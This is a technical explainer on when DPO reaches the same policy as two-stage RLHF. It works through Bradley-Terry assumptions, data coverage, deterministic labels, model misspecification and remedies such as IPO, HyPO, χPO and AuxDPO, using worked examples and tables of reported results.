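| Condition | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|
| The data include every prompt of interest | Training on English questions and expecting a guarantee for French ones |
| The data include every response the reference policy can produce | A dataset in which C never appears |
| Comparisons connect those responses | AB pairs and CD pairs, with nothing between the two groups |
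| One Bradley-Terry reward explains all the labels | Cyclic preferences, or labellers with different tastes |
| Label probabilities depend on the texts alone | Different labelling instructions for different sources |
| Reward differences are finite | A response that always wins |
| The model can represent π\* | A network too constrained to make the necessary changes |
| The optimiser finds the minimum | Training that stops early or gets stuck |

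The proof treats each prompt separately, so it guarantees nothing about a prompt without comparisons. In practice, networks do generalize from one prompt to another, but the proof does not use this.

The comparisons must connect all the responses, which is a stronger requirement than including every response in the data. If the data only compare A with B and C with D, they fix the odds within each pair, but the loss is the same whether the policy gives A and B together 90% of the probability or 10%. This could happen if a dataset only paired responses from the same model and different models never wrote the same response. The problem cannot arise if both responses in a pair are drawn independently from a mixture that covers every response, because every possible pair then has some chance of occurring.

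Pooling labellers can easily violate the requirement of a single Bradley-Terry reward, even if each labeller follows Bradley-Terry. Suppose half the labellers judge A, B and C by rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the other half flip a coin. In the pooled data, B beats A 69% of the time and C beats B 69% of the time. Bradley-Terry then predicts that C beats A 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%. No single reward function fits all three numbers, so adding AC pairs to the data would change the fitted reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the independence from the sampling distribution fragile because it relies on Bradley-Terry being true.

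Researchers have drawn different conclusions about whether DPO and RLHF reach the same policy when preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses DPO's minimiser without assuming that model and concludes that the two methods may converge to very different policies. Azar and colleagues prove that the methods have the same optimum even then, as long as RLHF uses a reward model that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs and such a minimiser exists. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) contains a similar lemma. If the two methods do reach different policies, the cause must lie outside these assumptions, for example in a reward model trained on different data or in networks that cannot represent the optimum.

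### When labels depend on more than the texts

A judge's bias toward long answers is compatible with the conditions. Length is a property of the text, so the preference for it becomes part of the reward, and DPO converges to the optimal policy for that flawed reward. The conditions fail if the label for the same two texts would depend on where they came from.

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset could produce such a case, because annotators judged some conversations by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Suppose the same request appears in both parts with the same two answers, and the detailed answer beats the refusal 73% of the time on helpfulness and 27% of the time on harmlessness. With unlimited data, DPO would learn a 50% preference for the detailed answer if the two parts were equal in size, and a 68% preference if helpfulness made up 90% of the data. The result again depends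 on the mixture weights, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change that.

Choosing pairs by score can also distort the labels. Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO to full rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, in which a judge picks the top response with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the next from the rest in the same way. If such a judge ranks A, B and C from the earlier example, and the dataset pairs the top response with a random one of the others, C beats A with the correct odds of e² to 1. The version of UltraFeedback described earlier forms its pairs this way from four responses.

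If the dataset keeps only the best and worst responses, the odds that C is preferred to A rise to e³ to 1, because rankings that place the two next to each other are discarded. DPO then learns that C is 3 points better than A instead of 2. It converges to about 28% for A, 32% for B and 40% for C, so C becomes the most common response instead of the rarest. OffSeeker selects data in a similar way by pairing a model's best attempts with its worst, although its judge may not behave like the one in this example.

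### The model and the optimiser

The proof assumes a tabular policy, which can set the probability of each response independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) stresses that the equivalence between rewards and policies holds for tabular policies, whereas language models have far fewer parameters than possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are about 10²²⁵ possible 48-token summaries. With so few parameters by comparison, changing the probability of one response changes those of many others. The proof still holds if the network can represent π\*, but otherwise the best available policy may depend on the mixture.

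For a tabular policy, each margin is a difference between two logits (unnormalised log-probabilities) plus a constant. This makes the loss convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Su and colleagues prove that, for softmax policies with suitably shrinking step sizes, stochastic gradient descent eventually reaches points where the gradient of the DPO loss is very small. This doesn't guarantee that the policy is near the optimum, because the gradient also becomes small when margins grow without limit, which happens if one response always wins.

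### Unlimited data need not be diverse

A trillion comparisons between responses A and B would let us estimate the difference in their rewards very precisely, but the reward of a third response, C, would remain unknown. Song and colleagues show that this problem can be severe, since a DPO policy can predict preferences well on the data and still be arbitrarily far from the reference policy in KL divergence.

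Proofs usually assume that the data is diverse. Chen and colleagues assume that every response has a positive probability of being sampled. Azar and colleagues prove that a loss related to DPO's has a unique minimum if the data and the reference policy cover the same responses.

Language models satisfy this assumption in theory. The usual output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so unlimited samples from even one model would eventually include every response. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion appears only about once per trillion samples, and the argument holds only if it appears often enough to measure how it compares with others. Common sampling settings also cut off unlikely tokens or always take the most likely one, so even unlimited sampling would never produce the excluded responses.

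### Labels that never vary

In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the reward difference between two responses depends on how often their preference labels disagree. If y₁ always beats y₂, σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) must equal 1, which requires an infinite reward difference. Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then gives y₂ zero probability for any β, so the KL penalty effectively stops constraining the policy.

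With such labels, the loss on a pair is −log σ(m), which has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin m grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three responses and one comparison of each pair, in which one response beat both others and a second beat the third. They trained for 18,000 steps with each of 10 random seeds, and DPO converged to producing only the top response at every penalty strength they tried.

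This can produce a worse policy than no training. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are still 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1, but the judge always picks the response with the higher reward. DPO then moves the policy towards producing C every time. A policy that always produces C has a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.05) = 3.0, so its value on the objective J is −1.0, compared with 0.35 for the reference policy and 0.56 for the optimal policy. The labels still give the correct order of the responses, but they no longer contain information about how much better C is.

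Deterministic labels are common when a model does the judging. In the film-review experiment of the DPO paper, the winner was whichever text the sentiment classifier scored higher, yet DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. In practice, training ends long before the limit, so a larger β still keeps the policy closer to the reference. The gradient weight of a pair falls below 0.01 at a margin of 5, which corresponds to a gap between log ratios of 5 if β = 1 and of 50 if β = 0.1.

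Small samples can produce unanimous labels by chance. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it 51% of the time. Unlimited labels fix this, but they don't help when the judge always prefers the same response. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less from unanimous labels in practice because its reward model usually underfits, which keeps the learned rewards finite.

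Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds of winning with the probability of winning. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy even if one response always wins. But IPO scores a response by its average win rate against the mixture μ, so its optimum depends on μ even if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The three-response example with noisy labels shows this dependence when β = 0.1 and both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ. If A makes up 80% of μ and B and C 10% each, IPO's optimal policy produces B 42% of the time and C 45%. If C makes up 80% and A and B 10% each, it produces B 29% of the time and C 55%. At the same β, DPO's optimal policy produces C more than 99.9% of the time under either mixture.

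## What happens when the data leave out some responses?

If a response never appears in the data, the DPO loss does not determine what probability the trained policy should give it. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If C is removed from the data, the loss with unlimited AB pairs still fixes the odds of B against A at 0.97 to 1. But the loss is the same whether the policy gives C 1% of the probability or 99%, as long as A and B share the rest in that ratio.

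The last two columns below show each policy's value of the objective J when C has its actual reward of 2 and when C is a terrible response with a reward of −2. The AB pairs look the same in both cases.

| Probability of C | Probabilities of A and B | DPO loss | J if C's reward is 2 | J if C's reward is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50%, 49% | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 21% | 40%, 39% | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
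| 99% | 0.5%, 0.5% | 0.58 | −0.93 | −4.89 |

For comparison, the reference policy has a J of 0.35 if C's reward is 2, and 0.15 if it is −2. A policy with the lowest possible DPO loss can therefore be optimal, or much worse than the model that training started from.

The model and the optimiser determine which of them training reaches. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for each response. Plain gradient descent then raises B's logit by 0.5, lowers A's by 0.5 and leaves C's unchanged. C's probability rises from 5% under the reference policy to 5.6%, whatever its reward. J rises from 0.35 to 0.46 if C is good and from 0.15 to 0.24 if C is bad. DPO misses the optimum in both cases but still improves on the reference policy.

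### Policies that fit the data and still fail

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. The reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never produces y₃. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. If the trained policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is zero whenever b = 0. A policy that produces y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly. This policy cannot be optimal for PPO with a KL penalty, whose optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite weight and so keeps the probability of y₃ at zero.

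Xu and colleagues conclude that the solutions PPO can find are a proper subset of those DPO can find. The subset is proper only because y₃ has a reference probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, the two sets are the same, because the implicit reward of any DPO solution is a reward model that fits the labels equally well, and maximising J with that reward model gives the same policy.

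Xu and colleagues also ran a small test with eight prompts, eight possible responses and simple neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response that was missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also gave some missing responses rewards that were too high, but PPO still gave those responses low probabilities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty on PPO's own samples.

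Song and colleagues object that the three-response construction relies on a label that never varies, which implies an infinite reward difference, and that it allows the implicit reward to be wildly wrong. Their own counterexample has neither weakness. It assumes that true rewards are bounded and that the implicit reward r̂, after adding the right constant for each prompt, is almost correct on the responses that the reference policy produces:

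$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y))^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Again the reference policy produces only y₁ and y₂. If we start from the optimal policy and lower the implicit rewards of both responses by √ε, the difference between them doesn't change, so the DPO loss is still at its minimum. But both probabilities shrink by a factor of e^(−√ε/β), and the lost probability has to go to y₃. With β = 0.1 and an error of only 0.01 in each reward, y₃ gets 9.5% of the probability.

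Because the reference probability of y₃ is zero, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity. This is their Proposition 4.1, and they prove the same for IPO. J penalises the KL divergence over everything the policy produces, but the DPO loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues express the missing condition as a limit on probability ratios. They assume that the reference policy wrote the data, so μ = π_ref. Global coverage then means that some finite constant C_glo satisfies

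$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

C_glo is defined over every policy, including one that always gives the rarest response, so it is at least one divided by that response's probability under the reference policy. In the ABC example, the rarest response is C, with a probability of 5%, so C_glo is 20.

Local coverage is a weaker condition that limits the ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some number ε_KL. The resulting constant is never larger than C_glo. In the ABC example, policies within a KL divergence of 0.5 can give C at most 38%, so the constant falls from 20 to about 7.5.

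With global coverage, small errors on the data do guarantee a good policy. The argument for this guarantee, Theorem 4.1, takes three steps:

1. The policy that DPO returns is optimal for its own implicit reward. Its shortfall in J is therefore at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from the optimal policy and one from the DPO policy.
2. That average is at most the root-mean-square error over the same pairs.
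3. Neither policy produces any response more than C_glo times as often as the reference policy does. Moving from their responses to pairs in the data therefore multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most C_glo.

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

With C_glo = 20 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in the reward differences, the DPO policy falls short of the optimum by at most 0.2.

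*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* argues that global coverage is not sufficient on its own, because a model that cannot express the true reward may learn the wrong one even from data that cover everything. Both results can be true, because the theorem also assumes that the error on the data is small, and such a model violates that assumption.

### Why bounded rewards help two-stage RLHF

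For two-stage RLHF, local coverage is enough if the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′. Song and colleagues first prove that the resulting policy then has a KL divergence of at most 2R′/β from the reference policy. They then follow the three steps above, replacing C_glo with the local constant for that KL bound. They call the limit on scores realistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards during PPO.

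In the ABC example with C missing, suppose the reward model correctly scores A at 0 and B at 1 and only outputs scores between −2 and 2. Its score for C is a guess, but whatever the guess, the optimal policy gives C a probability between 0.5% and 21%. Without a bound on the implicit reward, DPO can give C a probability of 99%.

The advantage is smaller than it sounds. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. A policy can stay within that limit while always producing one response whose reference probability is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. If such a response exists, the local constant is at least 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge the problem in general terms, noting that a policy with KL divergence ε_KL can have a probability ratio as large as e^(ε_KL/π(y)). With a KL divergence of 5, a policy can therefore give 10% probability to a response that is about 5 × 10²¹ times less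 likely under the reference policy.

The proof relies on a limit on how far the policy can move. Fresh samples are a practical way to enforce that limit, but the theorem does not show that the samples themselves make the difference. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has the same guarantee as RLHF if we discard every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β. Neither method gets any new labels, and they note that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give y₃ an arbitrarily high score.

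They leave open whether RLHF needs local coverage or would work with weaker coverage. They conjecture that, with a KL penalty, covering only the optimal policy would not be enough.

### Does this apply to real language models?

Song and colleagues describe global coverage as necessary for DPO to converge to the optimal policy, but in Proposition 4.1 they show only that without coverage, at least one policy satisfies the accuracy condition and has a very poor J. They do not show that training will find such a policy, and gradient descent on separate logits did not find one in the ABC example. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) words the result more carefully, saying that DPO needs global coverage to convert a small loss under the reference policy into a performance guarantee.

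The counterexamples also work only if the reference policy gives some responses a probability of exactly zero, which an ordinary softmax language model never does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) rule out such cases in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* by defining DPO to exclude any policy that produces responses the reference policy cannot.

With a softmax model, C_glo is finite but so large that the guarantee is useless. If the reference policy gives every token in a 48-token summary a probability of 50%, the whole summary has a probability of 0.5⁴⁸, so C_glo is at least 2.8 × 10¹⁴, even though the summary is a quite natural output for the model. Even with a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the theorem would allow a shortfall in the trillions.

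The worst case also becomes much milder. A policy that always wrote this summary would have a KL divergence of 33 from the reference policy, which lowers J by 3.3 points at β = 0.1. That may be a bad result, but J stays finite instead of falling to minus infinity. So we can't predict much about how a particular language model will behave from either the guarantee or the counterexample.

A related proof by Song and colleagues shows more directly why a tiny positive probability offers little protection. It uses a response that the reference policy rarely produces and whose implicit reward is much too high. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0, and DPO gets every implicit reward right except that of one response, which has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and an implicit reward of 2. The root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses is only 0.02, and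 the DPO loss with unlimited data would be less than 0.0001 above its minimum. At β = 0.1, however, the odds of that response are e²⁰ times higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy, so the trained policy produces it more than 99.99% of the time.

Training on unlimited data would eventually correct this error, because the error keeps the loss slightly above its minimum. But a dataset of 5,000 pairs has a 37% chance of not containing the response at all, in which case nothing in the data would correct the error.

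Huang and colleagues use this to construct a failure in which every response has positive probability. A prompt has four possible responses, and the learner knows that one of the two rare ones is excellent but not which:

| Response | Reference probability with 1,000 pairs | True reward | Reward the learner may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare and excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
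| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |

With 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.05, DPO would produce the bad rare response 96% of the time. Its average reward would be 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.5 for a policy that always gives the safe response.

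A stronger penalty helps here. At β = 0.1, the bad response gets only 13% and the safe one 87%. But a larger β also prevents useful changes. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate example in which no value of β works well.

They blame the form of the KL penalty, which lets a reward error multiply a response's probability by an amount that grows exponentially as β shrinks. Their alternative, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), replaces log(π_θ/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π_θ/π_ref + log(π_θ/π_ref). The added ratio penalizes very large increases in probability much more heavily. With the same wrong guess and β = 0.05, χPO's policy gives the bad rare response a probability of about 0.5%.

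With a suitably chosen β, χPO can provably compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The proof assumes that the responses in the data were sampled from the reference policy and that the model can represent the optimal policy under χPO's penalty.

### When other models wrote the data

Setting μ equal to π_ref simplifies the proofs, but it hides a distinction that matters for a typical preference dataset. The data mixture μ determines on which responses the implicit reward is likely to be accurate, while the reference policy π_ref determines the KL penalty. If the two differ, we need to replace π_ref with μ in the coverage ratio but keep π_ref in J.

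After this change, a softmax reference policy no longer ensures finite coverage. In the ABC example, suppose other models wrote the data and never produced C. C still has a reference probability of 5%, so every policy has a finite KL divergence from the reference. But the coverage ratio π(C)/μ(C) is infinite for any policy that can produce C.

Two-stage RLHF also loses part of its advantage. When the reference policy generates the data, keeping the learned policy close to it also keeps the learned policy close to the responses used to train the reward model. When the data come from other policies, even the reference policy may produce responses that are missing from the reward model's training data. Its KL divergence from itself is zero, so no KL limit can exclude it. Theorem 4.2, the guarantee for RLHF, would then require the mixture to cover every policy near the reference policy, a condition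 that can fail.

Including some of the reference policy's own responses prevents the worst of this. If they make up a tenth of the mixture, μ gives every response at least a tenth of its reference probability, so the ratio for any policy is at most ten times what it would be with the reference policy's data alone. The pairing also matters, because comparisons must still connect these responses to the others.

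A mixture can also cover the responses better than the reference policy does. If A, B and C each make up a third of the data and the pairs are independent draws, no policy can produce any of them more than three times as often as the mixture does. The global coverage constant is then 3 instead of 20. Borrowed data can help or hurt coverage, depending on whether the other models produce the responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

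### Can DPO judge responses it has never seen?

So far, the trained policy has had no way to learn about missing responses from the ones in the data. But a language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so if people preferred the clear explanations in the data, the model may learn to write clear explanations that the data don't include.

Song and colleagues show with a small example that this can work (Proposition 6.1). Each of three responses has two numerical features, and both the reward and the logits are weighted sums of the features. The data compare only y₁ with y₂:

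| Response | Features | Reward | Reference probability | Probability after DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 33% | 0.01% |
| y₂ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 33% | 1.1% |
| y₃, not in the data | (0, 1) | 10 | 33% | 98.9% |

The table uses reward weights of 1 and 10 for the two features, the reverse of the order in the published proof. The published order would make y₃ the worst response instead of the best, and the claim would not hold.

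Because y₂ beats y₁ 98.9% of the time, DPO learns a reward for y₂ that is 4.5 points higher than for y₁. Moving from y₁ to y₂ shifts half a unit from the first feature to the second, and moving from y₂ to y₃ does the same. The model therefore assigns y₃ a reward another 4.5 points higher and produces it almost every time. The probability of producing y₂ falls from 33% to 1.1%, even though y₂ won nearly all its comparisons.

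The ordinary coverage constant is infinite here because the data never contain y₃. Song and colleagues use a different measure, which is small when the features in the data vary along the direction of a given response's features. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common, this measure equals 2 for each of them and 10 for y₃. The comparisons therefore still cover y₃, though less well than y₁ and y₂.

The accuracy of such an inference depends on the features. Suppose A, B and C differ only in how detailed they are, with equal steps from A to B and from B to C, and the model can only learn a reward that changes by the same amount at each step. From AB pairs alone, it would assign C a reward of 2. If that is C's true reward, DPO would reach the optimal policy without any data on C. But readers may like detail only up to a point. If C's true reward is −2, the AB pairs and the trained policy would be the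 same, but J would be −0.28, below the reference policy's 0.15.

Song and colleagues tested both situations in simulations. With shared features, they used 100 responses described by 16 features, and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the best response's probability during training, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell.

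The other simulation had 500 responses with unrelated random rewards between −10 and 10, but the labelled pairs came from only half of them. Song and colleagues found that DPO increased the average probability of the missing responses, even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

DPO is commonly observed to lower the probabilities of both the winner and the loser. In the example with y₃, this happens because the model correctly rates a missing response above both. In Huang and colleagues' example, the safe response falls from 50% to 4% and the poor one from 49.9% to almost nothing because the model wrongly rates a missing response as excellent. The falling probabilities look alike in training logs, so telling the two cases apart requires sampling from the policy and judging the responses.

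### HyPO: a KL penalty on fresh samples

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), also by Song and colleagues, tries to keep DPO from moving too much probability to responses outside the data. Ideally, they would minimise the DPO loss subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence. Since the right limit is unknown, they add a penalty instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

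At every step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored preference pairs. It then samples new responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, and updates the current policy using both terms. The new responses need no labels or reward model, because the estimate requires only their probabilities under the two policies.

The β in the DPO loss is meant to control the same divergence, but it acts only through the stored responses. HyPO's extra term also applies to other responses the policy has started to generate. In the ABC example with C missing, a very small λ would lead to the policy that has the right odds of B against A and is otherwise as close as possible to the reference policy. That policy gives C a probability of about 5.6%, far below the 99% that DPO can reach. It is also below the optimum of 21%, because unlabelled samples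 carry no information about how good C is.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR summaries, using two sizes of Pythia and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

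The improvement is less certain for the smaller model than for the larger one, because the gap was 4.3 points over three runs and each method's win rate varied by about 2.5 points (one standard deviation) between seeds. When the larger model was trained for five passes through the data instead of one, it also stayed closer to the reference policy with HyPO than with DPO.

They then trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The HyPO runs also penalized long responses, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the KL term.

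HyPO uses the same number of labels as DPO but takes longer to train because it has to generate text. Training took four to five hours on TL;DR, compared with one to two for DPO, and 18 hours on UltraFeedback, compared with three. HyPO's win rate on TL;DR was still below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses than DPO's implicit reward does, a possibility their coverage theory does not address.

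## Does the mixture matter when the model cannot fit the preferences exactly?

The mixture matters even with unlimited data when the model cannot fit the preferences exactly. In the ideal case, the optimal policy predicts every preference correctly, so it minimises the DPO loss however often each pair occurs. If no available policy can do this, reducing errors on some pairs means allowing errors on others. This trade-off depends on how often each pair occurs, even if the data cover every response.

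### When the policy cannot express the true reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, by Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, examines what happens when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model but the policy class is too restricted. Let r\* be the true reward and 𝓡 the set of implicit rewards that the available policies can express. With n(y₁, y₂) comparisons of each pair, minimising the expected DPO loss selects

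$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{y_1,y_2} n(y_1,y_2)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y_1\succ y_2)\,\|\,p_r(y_1\succ y_2)\big)$$

where p_r is the preference that the reward r predicts. DPO thus projects r\* onto 𝓡. It finds the closest reward the model can express, and common pairs count for more in the distance. If r\* is in 𝓡, the distance is zero whatever the weights. Given a language model's limited number of parameters, however, Gopalan and colleagues expect r\* to lie outside 𝓡. In statistical terms, DPO is then misspecified.

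Their example has one prompt and three responses, Best, Good and Worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy produces each a third of the time. The trained policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for Best, Good and Worst are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. θ might control length, for instance, with Best short, Worst medium and Good long. The policy can favour short or long responses, but it cannot make both Best and Good more likely than Worst.

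With β = 1, which reproduces the published figures, each kind of pair calls for a different θ. Good should beat Worst by a margin of 1, which requires θ = 1. Best should beat Good by 1, which requires θ = −0.5. Best should also beat Worst by 2, which requires θ = −2. No single number satisfies all three, so the pair counts decide:

| Training | θ | Probabilities of Good, Best and Worst | Average reward |
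|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 50 Good–Worst pairs and 5 of each other kind | 0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 pairs of each kind | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |

In the unbalanced dataset, most pairs favour a long response over a medium one, so DPO shifts the policy towards longer responses. The best response becomes the least likely, although it wins most of its comparisons, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. These results use the exact preference probabilities, so sampling noise does not affect them.

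Two-stage RLHF would avoid this if its reward model learned the three rewards correctly. Optimising the same one-parameter policy for J could not then lower the average reward, because θ could always stay at 0. But a reward model with the same restriction as the policy would learn the same compromise from the same pairs, and the policy would then be optimised for that compromise.

### The proposed fix

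AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset δ(y) to each response's implicit reward during training. The offsets let the model fit preferences that the policy cannot express by itself. Without a restriction they could explain all the labels and leave the policy nothing to learn, so AuxDPO requires

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=0$$

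for a single prompt, and the average of this sum over prompts otherwise. Close to the reference policy, adding such offsets to the reward would not change which policy maximises J.

In the example, the condition requires Good and Best to have the same offset d, and we can set Worst's offset to zero. Fitting the rewards exactly then requires θ + d = 1 and −θ + d = 2, which gives d = 1.5 and θ = −0.5. This solution does not depend on the pair counts, and AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 on both datasets, with an average reward of 1.20.

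That is the right direction but not the optimum. At β = 1, the one-parameter policy with the highest J has θ close to −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. The proof for AuxDPO holds only when β is large enough that the policy barely moves from the reference.

For language models, AuxDPO trains two offsets per preference pair and replaces the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. This takes much more memory than DPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB on most of them, while DPO used about 29 GiB.

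Gopalan and colleagues tested it on MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either UltraFeedback or pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro, keeping a fifth of the questions for testing. The comparison included IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the winner's probability.

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro pairs |
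|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training on UltraFeedback with DPO made the model worse in biology, economics, health, history and law, while training with AuxDPO improved it in all five. AuxDPO also beat DPO at scoring the better answer higher in all 12 combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them.

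The language-model experiments compare algorithms on the same data and never vary the proportions of different pairs. They show that AuxDPO can improve accuracy, but not that it makes a language model less sensitive to the mixture. The offsets may also help in other ways, such as by absorbing the effect of wrong labels.

### When no reward can fit the labels

A policy that can set every probability freely avoids this problem but still predicts preferences from differences in reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study labels for which no reward function works. Write f(y₁, y₂) for the true log-odds that y₁ beats y₂. If the log-odds are differences in reward, they cancel around any triangle of responses:

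$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0$$

Wills and colleagues call the left-hand side the curl, and prove that a Bradley-Terry reward exists exactly when the average squared curl is zero. Cyclic preferences violate this condition, and preferences with a consistent order can too. In the earlier example where half the labellers flipped a coin, the log-odds are 0.80 for B over A, 0.80 for C over B and 1.05 for C over A, so the curl is 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.05 = 0.55.

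Even an unrestricted policy then depends on the mixture. Suppose AB and BC pairs are equally common. DPO's implicit reward is 1.60 higher for C than for A if AC pairs are very rare, 1.26 higher if all three kinds are equally common, and 1.05 higher if nearly all pairs are AC.

Wills and colleagues bound how far DPO's loss stays above the lowest loss any preference predictor could achieve. Their bound has one term for the model's limited capacity and one for the curl. A larger network can make the capacity term as small as desired but leaves the curl term unchanged. They also translate this excess loss into accuracy, which here means how often the policy shifts probability towards the preferred response of a pair, relative to the reference policy. An excess loss of 0.01 can lower this accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. They point out that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee better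 responses, because both responses in a pair may have become less likely.

Chen and colleagues give a condition that shows which errors DPO settles for. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, the unrestricted optimum satisfies, for every response i,

$$\sum_j \mu_j\,P_{ij}=\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where P_ij is the true probability that i beats j. DPO therefore gets each response's average win rate against the mixture right, even if it gets the individual comparisons wrong. A different mixture means different opponents and usually different rewards. The same rewards can satisfy the condition for every mixture only if they predict every P_ij correctly, which is the Bradley-Terry case.

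Even small changes in the mixture can matter. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a case with several types of user where raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. It stresses that neither small samples nor missing responses cause the reversal. In an example with summaries of different lengths, DPO prefers medium-length ones that no type of user strongly favours. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) found something similar in a simulation with two annotators, where the trained policy missed the responses that each annotator liked most.

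### The optimum in terms of winners and losers

Theorem 4.3 of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* offers another way to see the influence of the data. Let π_w be the distribution of winning responses and π_l that of losing ones. If the winner and loser of each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

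DPO therefore acts as if the reward were log(π_w/π_l), which favours responses that are more common among the winners than among the losers. If β = 1 and the losers come from the reference policy, the formula reduces to π_w, so DPO learns to imitate the winners. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the winners limits what DPO can achieve.

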